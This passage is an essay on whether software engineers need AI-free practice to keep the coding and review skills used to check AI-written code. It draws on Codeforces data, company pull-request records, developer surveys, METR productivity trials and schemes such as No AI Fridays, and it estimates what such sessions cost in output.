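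Such events are seldom as random as they look. When GitHub first released Copilot in 2021, it seems to have given access mainly to GitHub and Microsoft employees and maintainers of popular projects, according to *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025). To measure unaided skill, researchers also need a setting where programmers can't use AI.

### Competitive programmers

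Competitive programmers solve short, hard puzzles under a time limit. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao, a professor of marketing at Washington University in St. Louis, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, the main competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces rates its users on their contest results, much as in chess. Practice is unsupervised and doesn't affect the rating. The site banned AI from its contests in September 2024 but can't enforce the ban.

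Yao linked 2,480 of these users to the rosters of two contests that do keep AI out, one for university teams of three and one for school students. Contestants in both have to qualify for the finals, which are supervised and normally held in person.

The Codeforces records don't show who used AI, so Yao had to infer it. A programmer working alone often submits a solution, learns that it fails, finds the bug and tries again. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution will often succeed the first time. Yao therefore combined three measures into one score:

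- the share of problems a user solved on the first attempt
- the typical number of attempts per solved problem
- how often the user resubmitted within 30 minutes of a failure

AI use should raise the first and lower the other two. Rapid retries should become less common because fewer attempts fail and because people can't quickly fix code they didn't write.

Among 5,283 ordinary users (those on neither roster), those with a stronger AI-like pattern improved more slowly. Of two users with the same starting rating, the one whose AI-like score was one standard deviation higher gained, on average, about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release. That shortfall is about 6% of the average gain of about 300 points. For the 1,407 users on the rosters, the shortfall was under 4 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

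The shortfall among ordinary users was also larger for those who started later. For the same difference in score, it was about 6 points among people who entered their first rated contest by 2018, 16 among those who first entered between 2019 and mid-2021, and 34 among those who first entered after that. Ratings are relative, so these users fell behind their peers but didn't necessarily lose skill. The result is evidence about how people develop programming skill.

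In the university contest, where contestants had no AI, the association was reversed for newer programmers. Those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems (about 0.16 per standard deviation, against an average of 4.8). This result is based on 67 people and was no longer statistically significant when Yao included less active contestants.

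Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them while others use it to practise better. The two groups look alike on Codeforces, but the qualifying rounds remove most of the first group. Alternatively, people who expect a test without AI may practise differently, and the data can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to a company considering AI-free tests, because if the contests only select people, such tests would show which engineers can still code but wouldn't make anyone better at it.

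### Would improving programmers look the same?

Programmers who improve should also solve more problems on the first attempt, even without AI. Yao checked this with records from before ChatGPT's release. When a user's rating rose by 100 points, their share of first-attempt solutions rose by 0.43 percentage points and they needed slightly fewer attempts per problem. Improving programmers show part of the pattern, but only weakly. The newest users' first-attempt share rose by 5.9 percentage points more than that of users who had started by 2018. A rating gain of 300 points would explain about 1.3 of those percentage points.

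Improvement is also a poor explanation for the slower progress. If the people with high scores were mainly those who were getting better, they should have gained more rating points than others, but they gained fewer.

It is less clear that the score identifies AI users. Established users didn't move towards the pattern when ChatGPT came out. People who had started between 2019 and mid-2021, before Copilot or ChatGPT, looked the same as later starters at the same stage of their careers. The newest users had no advantage on the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to give a correct answer, and their largest advantage was on fairly hard ones. Yao accepts that a gradual change in habits, along with beginners maturing, could explain the shift just as well as AI use.

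Choice of problems is another possible explanation. A user who sticks to puzzles well within her reach will solve most of them on the first try and will probably improve slowly, with or without AI. Yao's rating comparison adjusts for the user's starting rating but not for the difficulty of her practice problems. If this were the explanation, though, people who started by 2018 should also show a clear shortfall, and theirs was too small to distinguish from zero.

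The contrast between ordinary and elite users is also fragile. Yao had to leave out users who practised too little after ChatGPT's release, which removed 43% of the roster group and 34% of the others. With a looser cut-off, the roster group also showed a significant shortfall. The link between the pattern and slower progress among ordinary users is more dependable, but it is an association with a style of practice that may or may not involve AI.

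### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The paper's preferred estimate of AI's own effect is an increase of about 1.5 times, and even that is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

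The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company made up much of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
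| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She was probably reading less carefully, although a reviewer can also approve without comment after a careful reading that finds no problems.

These reviewers seem to have run out of time, and the records don't show whether they had also lost skill. By the end, no person reviewed roughly one pull request in three, so reviewers' skill could not affect those changes. An afternoon of AI-free practice would also have left reviewers less time for a queue they were already failing to keep up with. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go without human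 review. For a team this overloaded, setting those rules seems more urgent than practice.

This company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so it may be an extreme case. The evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 AI-related repositories, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell below 30% at its lowest, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any use of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made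 by people working with AI received no explicit review before being closed.

### What a flat revert rate leaves out

The share of changes that the company reverted fell slightly, even though people were reviewing fewer of them. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The fall in reverts is somewhat reassuring, because the company would probably have had to undo more changes if reviewers had started letting through much worse code.

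But the revert rate depends on both how many faults enter review and how many reviewers catch. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a fault and reviewers catch six, so four get through. Then a better agent puts faults in only six of every 100 changes, and reviewers catch two. Four still get through, so the revert rate stays the same, although the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 60% to 33%. Automated review could also hide a decline by catching faults that people used to catch. Google's falling rollbacks, described earlier, are ambiguous for the same reasons.

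At a steady rate of four faults in every 100 changes, 3.1 times as many changes would mean about three times as many faults reaching customers.

Reverts also include only the faults that someone noticed, traced to a change and chose to undo. If the billing function left out customer 201, months might pass before anyone complained. An engineer would probably delete the stray `- 1` in a new pull request, which would count as a bug fix, not a revert. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the bug-fix pull requests fixed old bugs or new ones written by AI.

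The researchers checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of such a change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers were apparently just busier. The check misses repairs by colleagues and problems that surfaced after two weeks, as a billing error might well do.

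Code can also get worse without failing. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises research on public projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. Teams seldom revert a change just because it is hard to follow, but it makes later reviews of that code harder. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

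### Who succeeds with a coding agent

Engineers' coding skill would matter less if people without it could direct agents just as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. From each transcript, a model inferred the user's occupation where possible, rated their expertise at the task and judged whether they got what they wanted. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the user got what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation.

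People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%. Expertise at the task made a bigger difference. Users the model rated as novices reached verified success 15% of the time, while those it rated intermediate or better did so 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

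Expertise here means knowing the task at hand. Anthropic's example of a beginner is a senior engineer asking her first question about Rust. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong at month-end. She might well catch the billing error by comparing the number of bills with the number of customers, even if she knows nothing about `range`.

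Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming. It sells the agent, so it benefits if people without that background believe this. A model rated both expertise and success, and the ratings may be partly circular. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Occupation is also a rough guide to coding ability, since some scientists and analysts write code every day.

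The definition of success is a bigger weakness for code review. An engineer could ask for the billing function, see it pass tests with 200 and 250 customers, and commit it, and the session would count as a verified success. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards or whether it failed. Its figures therefore measure who can get an agent to finish a job, which may take much less coding skill than noticing that the job was done wrong. In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, too, students' coding skill made no difference to the game the agent built, but it predicted how well they understood the code.

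## Surveys and interviews with developers

Work records show what engineers merged and approved, but researchers have to ask engineers whether they feel their skills slipping and whether they do anything about it. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so they were still checking most of what Claude produced. One engineer estimated that the job had shifted by 70% or more towards reviewing and revising code.

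### Anthropic's worried engineers

Some staff were afraid of losing the deeper skills they needed to write and critique code. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but that this reading teaches you how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer gets the fix without learning about the system.

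Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions from memory, but never learned the newer tools and now has to ask the AI about them. A third worried that skipping the easy version of a task would leave them unprepared for a harder one. All three accounts are mainly about learning less, which the Trio experiment also measured, and they are weaker evidence that people lose skills they already have.

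Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for the problem that engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may weaken those skills. This combines the first two claims in the argument for AI-free practice. One employee worried about this much more than about being unable to work alone, because weaker skills would make it harder to use AI safely on the tasks they cared about. A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a talented junior engineer, and said it took experience to recognise the danger. Her example illustrates why reviewers need experience, but it doesn't show that she would lose hers by writing less code.

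One senior engineer was less concerned for themselves because they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like. They had learned this by doing software engineering "the hard way", and thought someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

Some engineers deliberately practise without AI. One engineer quoted by Anthropic occasionally solves a problem by hand even when they know Claude could do it, and says, "It helps me keep myself sharp." Because the problems come from their job, they also learn about that part of the system, which an exercise from a puzzle site wouldn't teach them. Anthropic doesn't report how many people do this, how often, or whether it makes them better reviewers.

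### The engineers who aren't worried

Other employees rejected the worry for different reasons. One said they still had to think problems through when using Claude, and that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. If both are right about their own skills, they don't need AI-free practice.

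A third agreed that their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if they needed to, adding, "I just don't need them anymore!" A fourth objected to the word "rusty" because it assumes that programming will one day go back to how it was before AI, which this engineer didn't expect. Both replies make sense for writing code but less so for reviewing it, because an engineer who plans to recover her skills when she needs them has to notice that she needs them. If she approves the billing function that drops customer 201, she gets no sign that she missed something.

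Several staff compared the change to earlier moves to higher-level languages, much as Danjou does. One was glad to have learned to build basic data structures by hand but no longer thought doing so was important. Another pointed out that because of those earlier moves, most engineers no longer understand in depth how a program handles memory.

Anthropic doesn't say how many people held each of these views, so we can't tell whether the worried engineers were a majority or a handful. The answers weren't anonymous, and the staff were talking to their employer about its main product, which may have made some of them play down their concerns. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people to respond, and people with strong opinions in either direction may have responded faster. The staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at the time. Claude writes far more of Anthropic's code now, and some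 of the people who were relaxed in 2025 may feel differently.

### From writing code to checking it

Engineers outside Anthropic also report spending less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible participants, and 95 of them also completed the second. Participants rated whether they spent more or less time designing, writing, refactoring, reviewing, testing and debugging code when they used an assistant. Most reported spending less time on most of these tasks, and 82% reported spending less time writing code.

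Over the six months, the balance shifted modestly towards checking. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the time saved goes into what they call supervisory engineering work: directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. This is broader than code review, because an engineer who writes a careful prompt shapes the code before there is anything to review.

The study has an advantage over most surveys because it followed the same people. But both surveys were open only to engineers who were using AI assistants at the time, so anyone who gave up the tools between October and April, perhaps out of worry about their skills, couldn't take part in the second. Vella and Blincoe also asked about skill development but left the answers out of this paper. It therefore supports the premise that engineers write less code but doesn't show how that affects them.

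JetBrains, which makes programming tools, got similar results on workload from a much larger survey of 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news story about the report, 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 46% felt less ownership of their code.

Experience seems to affect how developers judge the AI's work. Of those with one or two years' experience, 60% thought its solutions were slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. The AI may be better than most beginners, and beginners may also be worse at spotting flaws in its solutions. A survey can't separate these explanations.

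### Less time in the debugger

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked what people stop doing when they work with AI. Between June and September 2026, respondents rated 26 statements about programming from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The analysis covers 48 people who had used AI, of whom 33 were software engineers and the rest were students, researchers or teachers.

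| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I use a debugger to step through code line by line | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I have control over the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I review other developers' code in pull requests | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I break a large problem into smaller parts before writing code | 4.23 | 3.67 |
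| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

A debugger pauses a running program and lets an engineer run it one line at a time and watch the values change. If she stepped through the billing function with 201 customers, she would see the starting position go from 0 to 100 and the loop end without putting the last customer in a batch. Of the 48 respondents, 29 rated their use of a debugger lower with AI and three rated it higher.

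Respondents agreed about equally in both cases that they found and fixed bugs, which suggests they still fixed about as many. Presumably the AI now does much of the tracing that they used to do with the debugger. Other surveys suggest that developers often hand debugging to AI. At Anthropic, 55% of staff used Claude for it every day, more than for any other coding task. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 61% said they use AI for debugging. Yet Shen and Tamkin counted debugging among the skills needed to oversee AI-written code.

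The result on breaking problems down is weaker. Of the 48, 21 said they did this less with AI, 21 rated it the same and six said they did it more. The difference is statistically significant under the main correction for testing 26 statements at once, but not under a stricter one, which the debugger result passes. If the difference is real, it would matter for review. An engineer who divides the billing job into parts would probably treat the customers left over after the last full batch as a separate case, and could then easily ask what happens when only one is left over.

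These ratings don't show that the respondents have become worse at debugging or at breaking down problems, because they rated whether they do these things, not how well. An engineer who seldom does either when she works with AI may still do both well without it. But if she nearly always works with AI, she gets little practice at either. A team that wanted to hold AI-free sessions could reasonably spend them on the activities near the top of the table.

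The comparison also depends on memory. Some respondents must have been recalling how they worked years ago, and people who miss the old way of working may remember being more careful than they were. Respondents with at least five years' experience reported a much bigger difference between the two ways of working, about 0.64 points on average compared with 0.10 for the others, who numbered only 14. The more experienced respondents may have lost more good habits, or they may be more nostalgic.

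Mali and colleagues also asked nine people who had never programmed with AI to rate it. They expected to find and fix far fewer bugs with it, rating that statement 1.78 points lower, while the 48 users rated it only 0.10 lower. The nine may have avoided AI because they disliked it, but their answers show how much opinion can affect a rating when people have no experience with AI.

### Developers who avoid AI on purpose

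In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 59% of developers said they deliberately avoid AI in their jobs or studies, according to IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*. Fear of losing their skills was one of the main reasons, at 17%.

The 59% is surprisingly high for a group that uses AI so much. Stack Overflow reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day, and TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% use no AI tools. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of respondents use AI and also avoid it on purpose. Most of the avoiders would then keep AI out of only some of their work. They could include an engineer who writes one function a week by hand to stay in practice, but equally one who won't paste customers' data into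 a chatbot.

The 17% is poor evidence of how many developers avoid AI to protect their skills. IT Brew doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it covers only people who avoid AI, about 10% of developers avoid it to protect their skills, and if it covers everyone who answered, 17% do. TechRadar also reports 17%, but for developers concerned that AI may replace them. The two outlets may be describing the same answer, in which case some of the 17% were probably thinking about their jobs, not their skills. Engineers with that worry have little reason to practise coding by hand, and might do better to practise directing agents.

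Multiplying these percentages by the survey's total responses would not give accurate numbers of people, because Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses but only about 14,400 people answered its question on attitudes to AI. Respondents also chose to take part, and Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Developers who ask an AI agent all their questions probably visit less often, so the survey may overstate how many developers avoid AI.

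### Judging one's own skill

Developers can say fairly reliably whether they avoid AI, what they hand over to it and what worries them, but they are less reliable about its effects on their own work. Mali and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 programming tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI. Vella and Blincoe note that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and newer tools may well save time, but these experienced developers misjudged work they had just done, and it is harder to judge how one's skill has changed over two years.

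Engineers can easily overestimate their skills. An engineer whose agent fixes every bug never gets stuck, so she doesn't find out that she would get stuck without it. Her confidence isn't evidence that she is right, since the programmers Kaufman and Murali studied were as confident about the wrong assertions as about the correct ones. When she does test herself, she may test the wrong skill, like a pilot who checks only that she can still fly by hand.

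A developer can also underestimate her own skill. After months of using an agent, she finds writing a function by hand painfully slow and has to look up the name of a command. Some of this may wear off within a day, and little of it need affect her judgement of other people's code. Agents also tend to get the easy tasks, so the work she still does herself is harder than what she used to do.

Cassidy Williams, senior director of developer experience at GitHub, told IT Brew that one sign of lost ability is being unable to answer questions about the code you produce. This sign is useful, but a skilled programmer who only skimmed an agent's work couldn't answer the questions either. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, would watch for rising rates of defects and security incidents. These measures don't rely on self-assessment, but like revert rates, they also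 reflect how good the agent is. He also suggests that engineers defend aloud their decisions to accept the AI's code, which would at least expose a reviewer who hadn't read it.

People sometimes judge themselves accurately. The AI users in the Trio trial reported learning less than the others, and the students who built games with an agent knew that they understood their code less. But both groups were judging something that had happened within the hour, and many of the students had never known the material. Someone who loses a skill gradually has no single recent event to judge. An AI-free session might provide one by showing an engineer where she gets stuck without help. If she only writes code in the session, however, she still won't learn how many faults she misses in code written by someone else.

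## No-AI sessions in practice

Most engineers who describe their AI-free sessions spent them writing code, and none seems to have measured whether they reviewed code better afterwards. They describe what they did, why they started and how it felt. Their accounts are still useful for planning a session because the engineers disagree about almost every rule.

### One day a week

Adamakis (2025), a senior software engineer, explains in *No AI Mondays* why he starts each week without AI, using only his editor and what he can work out himself. He knew how to write unit tests and could spot a misleading one, so letting AI write them just saved him time. Then he began testing with Storybook, a tool for building the parts of a web page separately, and couldn't trace why a test had failed. AI fixed the errors, but he realised that he wasn't learning anything.

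If he gets stuck on a Monday, he works through the problem himself. The rest of the week, he uses AI only for repetitive work he already understands, such as converting types, and figures out unfamiliar things himself. This rule probably helps him more than the Mondays do, since it applies on more days. He is afraid that unused skills fade, but he hadn't yet learned Storybook testing, so the trial with the Trio library is better evidence for his approach than the research on forgetting. He says the Mondays are sometimes uncomfortable and doesn't claim that they have made him better at anything.

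On the 2026 website *No AI Fridays*, someone who posts as lazilyevaluated suggests that whole teams do something similar on Fridays. The rules are to turn off AI assistants for the day, write code by hand and read the documentation. The reasons include skill formation, with a link to the Trio trial, lower AI bills and the pleasure of coding. Another suggestion is to use the day to look back at choices the AI has made for the team, which involves reviewing code, unlike most of the other suggestions.

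The author jokes that, "as the CEO of HTMX", they have made No AI Fridays compulsory. htmx is a small library for building web pages, and a page explaining its running jokes says that its creator once declared everyone CEO. Anyone can register for the title. The No AI Fridays site lists no other company, so No AI Fridays is a proposal, not a record of a company trying it.

### A month without AI

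In *No Sloptober*, Onarheim (2026) challenged developers to give up AI based on language models for all of October, at home and at work. ("Slop" is slang for careless AI output.) His suggested "hard core" version excludes chatbots, agents, AI code review and the AI summaries above search results. He makes allowances for people whose employers insist on AI, and lets each participant decide whether to use translation tools.

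Onarheim's list of things to do with the month starts with reviewing and cleaning up code that AI has already written in one's own projects. It also includes learning a new programming language, making a game and solving code katas, which are short exercises that programmers repeat for practice. He also drafts a message to a manager, proposing that the team cut its AI use and measure its speed, incident rate and costs. An incident rate would at least give some evidence of faults that reach customers, although a month is short and the rate has the same weakness as the revert rate. He asked participants to write about their experience, good or bad, but none seems to have published an account yet.

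In *One month without AI*, a developer who blogs as Bustikiller (2026) gives the most detailed description of what leads someone to stop using AI. They began with autocomplete and progressed to handing whole tasks to several agents at once, in a codebase they were fairly new to. Some tasks they could have done in 20 minutes took an agent five minutes and then took them two days to review, because they kept switching between agents. They stopped reading the agents' descriptions of the changes, and noticed that they hadn't written a line of code for months. Eventually a coworker pointed out that a test in one of their pull requests didn't test the situation the change was about.

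Bustikiller writes that you start accepting code you would once have rejected "just because you cannot tell why it's bad". AI-free practice is supposed to prevent this, but the account also contains other explanations. Bustikiller was overloaded, had stopped paying attention and had never learned the codebase well. A month of working in the codebase by hand would help them learn it even if their programming skill had not faded. Reviewing one change at a time might have helped with the overload and inattention, even with the agents still running.

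Longer breaks are rarer. According to AIToolly's *The Manual Coding Retreat* (2026), Miguel Conner, an AI engineer, spent three months in Brooklyn coding by hand, which few people with a job could do.

### Keeping some work for oneself

Other developers choose certain work to do without AI instead of scheduling AI-free time. Sethi had used Claude Code for everything from fixing his website's layout to generating small throwaway programs before he wrote *I'm no longer using coding assistants on personal projects* (2026). He still thinks the tools write code as well as a junior or intermediate developer, or better, for most tasks. The Anthropic engineer who occasionally solves a work problem by hand takes a similar approach. Cassidy Williams of GitHub told IT Brew that people who want to keep their manual skills can simply open an editor and write code.

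Nothing forces engineers to practice in their own time, either. Bustikiller had already decided not to accept AI contributions to LibreWeddingPlanner, an open-source project they maintain, and still lost control of their code at work. They probably did little programming for the project in those months, since they say they had written no code themselves. Keeping AI out of a project protects an engineer's programming skills only if they work on the project, and other things easily fill evenings and weekends.

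A personal project also teaches an engineer nothing about the system she reviews.

### What employers have tried

Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* is the closest thing to an employer's written scheme for no-AI sessions. Teams of three to 15 people do their normal work for two days, using AI as much as possible on the first day and avoiding it on the second. They may make exceptions if avoiding AI would block something essential. Everyone writes down how each day went, and the team then spends about 15 minutes comparing notes and agreeing on one to three practices to keep. Atlassian suggests repeating the exercise monthly or quarterly.

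Atlassian's own researchers ran the exercise with about 120 people. On the day without AI, over 80% felt the urge to ask it something and nearly a quarter used it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use AI. Atlassian, which sells an AI assistant, doesn't say how many of the 120 were engineers, and most of its example tasks are office work such as drafting and preparing for meetings.

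Unlike the other schemes, Atlassian's is meant to find out where AI helps. Someone who slips and uses AI therefore learns something about her habits, and Atlassian tells people that slips are fine. In a session meant for practice, someone who slips misses some of that practice. If a quarter of engineers use AI without noticing, a team can't tell from its calendar how much practice anyone got.

Atlassian's participants also seem to have liked the AI day. They found priority work much easier and felt less stressed, and 64% called their work engaging. Atlassian gives no matching figures for the day without AI, so it isn't clear whether people enjoyed that day less. No AI Fridays and No Sloptober are both promoted as making coding by hand fun again, but it would be risky for a team to rely on that to keep people coming.

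At least one team has apparently introduced weekly AI-free sessions. You On AI's *Controlled Friction as Engineering Practice*, a companion page to a book, mentions that Edo Segal started them for his own team. It compares them to pilots' recurrent training.

No employer appears to have published a policy that gives engineers regular AI-free time to preserve their skill. Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role nor ...*, reported in late October that Amazon had told its software engineers that not every task needs AI, but the company's aim was to discourage "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using as much AI as possible for its own sake, because consumption was surging. An Amazon engineer may now find it easier to write a function by hand without having to explain herself, but she has no time set aside for practice. The easiest way for her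 to follow the advice is to stop using AI for trivial tasks, which would teach her the least.

### What a session costs

Suppose an engineer gets *s* times as much done in an hour with AI as without it. If she spends a fraction *f* of her time without AI, her output falls from *s* to (1 − *f*)*s* + *f*. As a share of what she would otherwise have produced, she loses

*f*(1 − 1/*s*).

At *s* = 1.5, she gets two-thirds as much done in an AI-free hour, so she loses a third of an hour's output. One AI-free day in five therefore reduces her total output by 0.2 × 1/3, or 6.7%. Half a day a fortnight is one-twentieth of her time and reduces her output by 1.7%. The loss can't exceed *f*, however good the AI gets, because at worst she produces nothing in the session.

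The fraction is easy to choose, but nobody knows *s* very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In it, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). They listed real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 19% slowdown makes *s* about 0.84, so an AI-free day would have increased output. The developers mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

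METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so *s* would be 10 for those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may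 have put some people off. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the trial found.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive chart of their data, and these count as large time savings but add little value. The value figures are a better guide to what a team loses in an AI-free session, but METR doubts even those. Its own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were about their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

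| Source of the estimate | *s* | Cost of one day a week | Cost of half a day a fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 0.84 | 3.8% gain | 1.0% gain |
| METR's second trial, new developers | 1.04 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| METR's survey, value (lowest median) | 1.4 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| METR's survey, value (highest median) | 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
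| METR's survey, speed | 3 | 13.3% | 3.3% |

Half a day a fortnight loses little output in every row of the table, so a team could reasonably try it without first agreeing on *s*. A full day a week loses a significant amount if the survey is anywhere near right.

*No AI Fridays* argues that if the gains from AI are so big, giving up one day a week shouldn't be a difficult trade-off. By the formula, a bigger gain means the team loses more output on that day. The argument still has some merit, because a team that works three times as fast for four days gets far more done than it did before AI. But a manager who compares the team with a competitor that uses AI all five days will see that it gets 13% less done.

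The value of *s* also depends on the engineer. It measures her speed with AI relative to her speed without it, so it rises if she gets slower at working by hand, even if the AI stays the same. The sessions then set her work back further just when she has more reason to hold them, and she may mistake the higher *s* for an improvement in the AI.

### Choosing the rules

**Length and frequency.** The organisers choose a day or a month mainly because it is easy to remember. Skills seem to fade over months, so a weekly session may be more frequent than necessary, but the research on forgetting doesn't establish the minimum amount of practice for engineers who still read code every day. Tasks in the first METR trial took two hours on average, even though the developers knew their projects well. A one-hour session would often end just as an engineer got stuck, and getting stuck and unstuck may be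 what teaches her most. Half a day seems a sensible minimum for real work.

A month without AI once a year reduces annual output by 2.8% at *s* = 1.5, less than half the reduction from a weekly day. An engineer would have time to get over the initial clumsiness and relearn part of the system, but she could forget it again over the next 11 months. A month is also much harder to arrange. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month, although METR considers this weak evidence.

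The day of the week may matter too. The simulator results with busy pilots are a reason to hold sessions on a quiet day and avoid release days.

**Real work or exercises.** The formula assumes that the engineer does useful work in the session. If she does coding exercises, the team loses all of her output for that time instead of a third of it. A day of exercises each week would reduce her output by 20%, and half a day each fortnight would reduce it by 5%. Real work also teaches her about the system she reviews. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found more of the faults in code they had written than in code they had never seen.

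When sessions use real work, people choose easy tasks. The METR developers who held back tasks did so even though they were being paid to take part in a trial, and an engineer with a deadline has even more reason to save a hard problem until she can use her agent. A team could avoid this by choosing the task beforehand, perhaps an old bug that nobody has had time to fix. Exercises make more sense for a skill that an engineer's current work never requires, or for a junior engineer who needs to make beginners' mistakes where they do no harm.

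**AI search.** Becker and colleagues banned every tool based on a language model, including autocomplete, but allowed search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes. Onarheim bans AI summaries in search results, and Atlassian advises avoiding them where possible. Onarheim's ban is better for practice, because reading a summary can mean using AI to debug. An engineer who searches for why her code skips the last batch may find a summary at the top of the page that explains how `range` works and gives the corrected line. A documentation page also explains `range`, but she has to work out for herself that it applies to her bug. Adamakis regards searching without AI as a skill in itself, since you have to phrase the question, ignore irrelevant results and try again.

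**AI review of hand-written code.** No Sloptober bans this, while No AI Fridays encourages it because the engineer can learn from the comments. Encouraging it seems better to me, provided she first finishes the code, checks it herself and writes down what she thinks might be wrong. The colonoscopists rarely found out what they had missed, but an engineer can get comments from an AI reviewer within minutes. She should do her own check first because, in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people who saw AI comments first mostly looked where the comments pointed. She should also expect some of the comments to be mistaken, and deciding which ones is useful practice.

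**Writing, debugging or finding faults.** Nearly all these schemes have engineers practise writing code. If the purpose is better review, debugging and fault-finding look more promising, both for the reasons Shen and Tamkin gave when they designed the Trio quiz and because developers report using a debugger much less since they started using AI. The Trio trial suggested that retyping an agent's code would be a poor use of the time.

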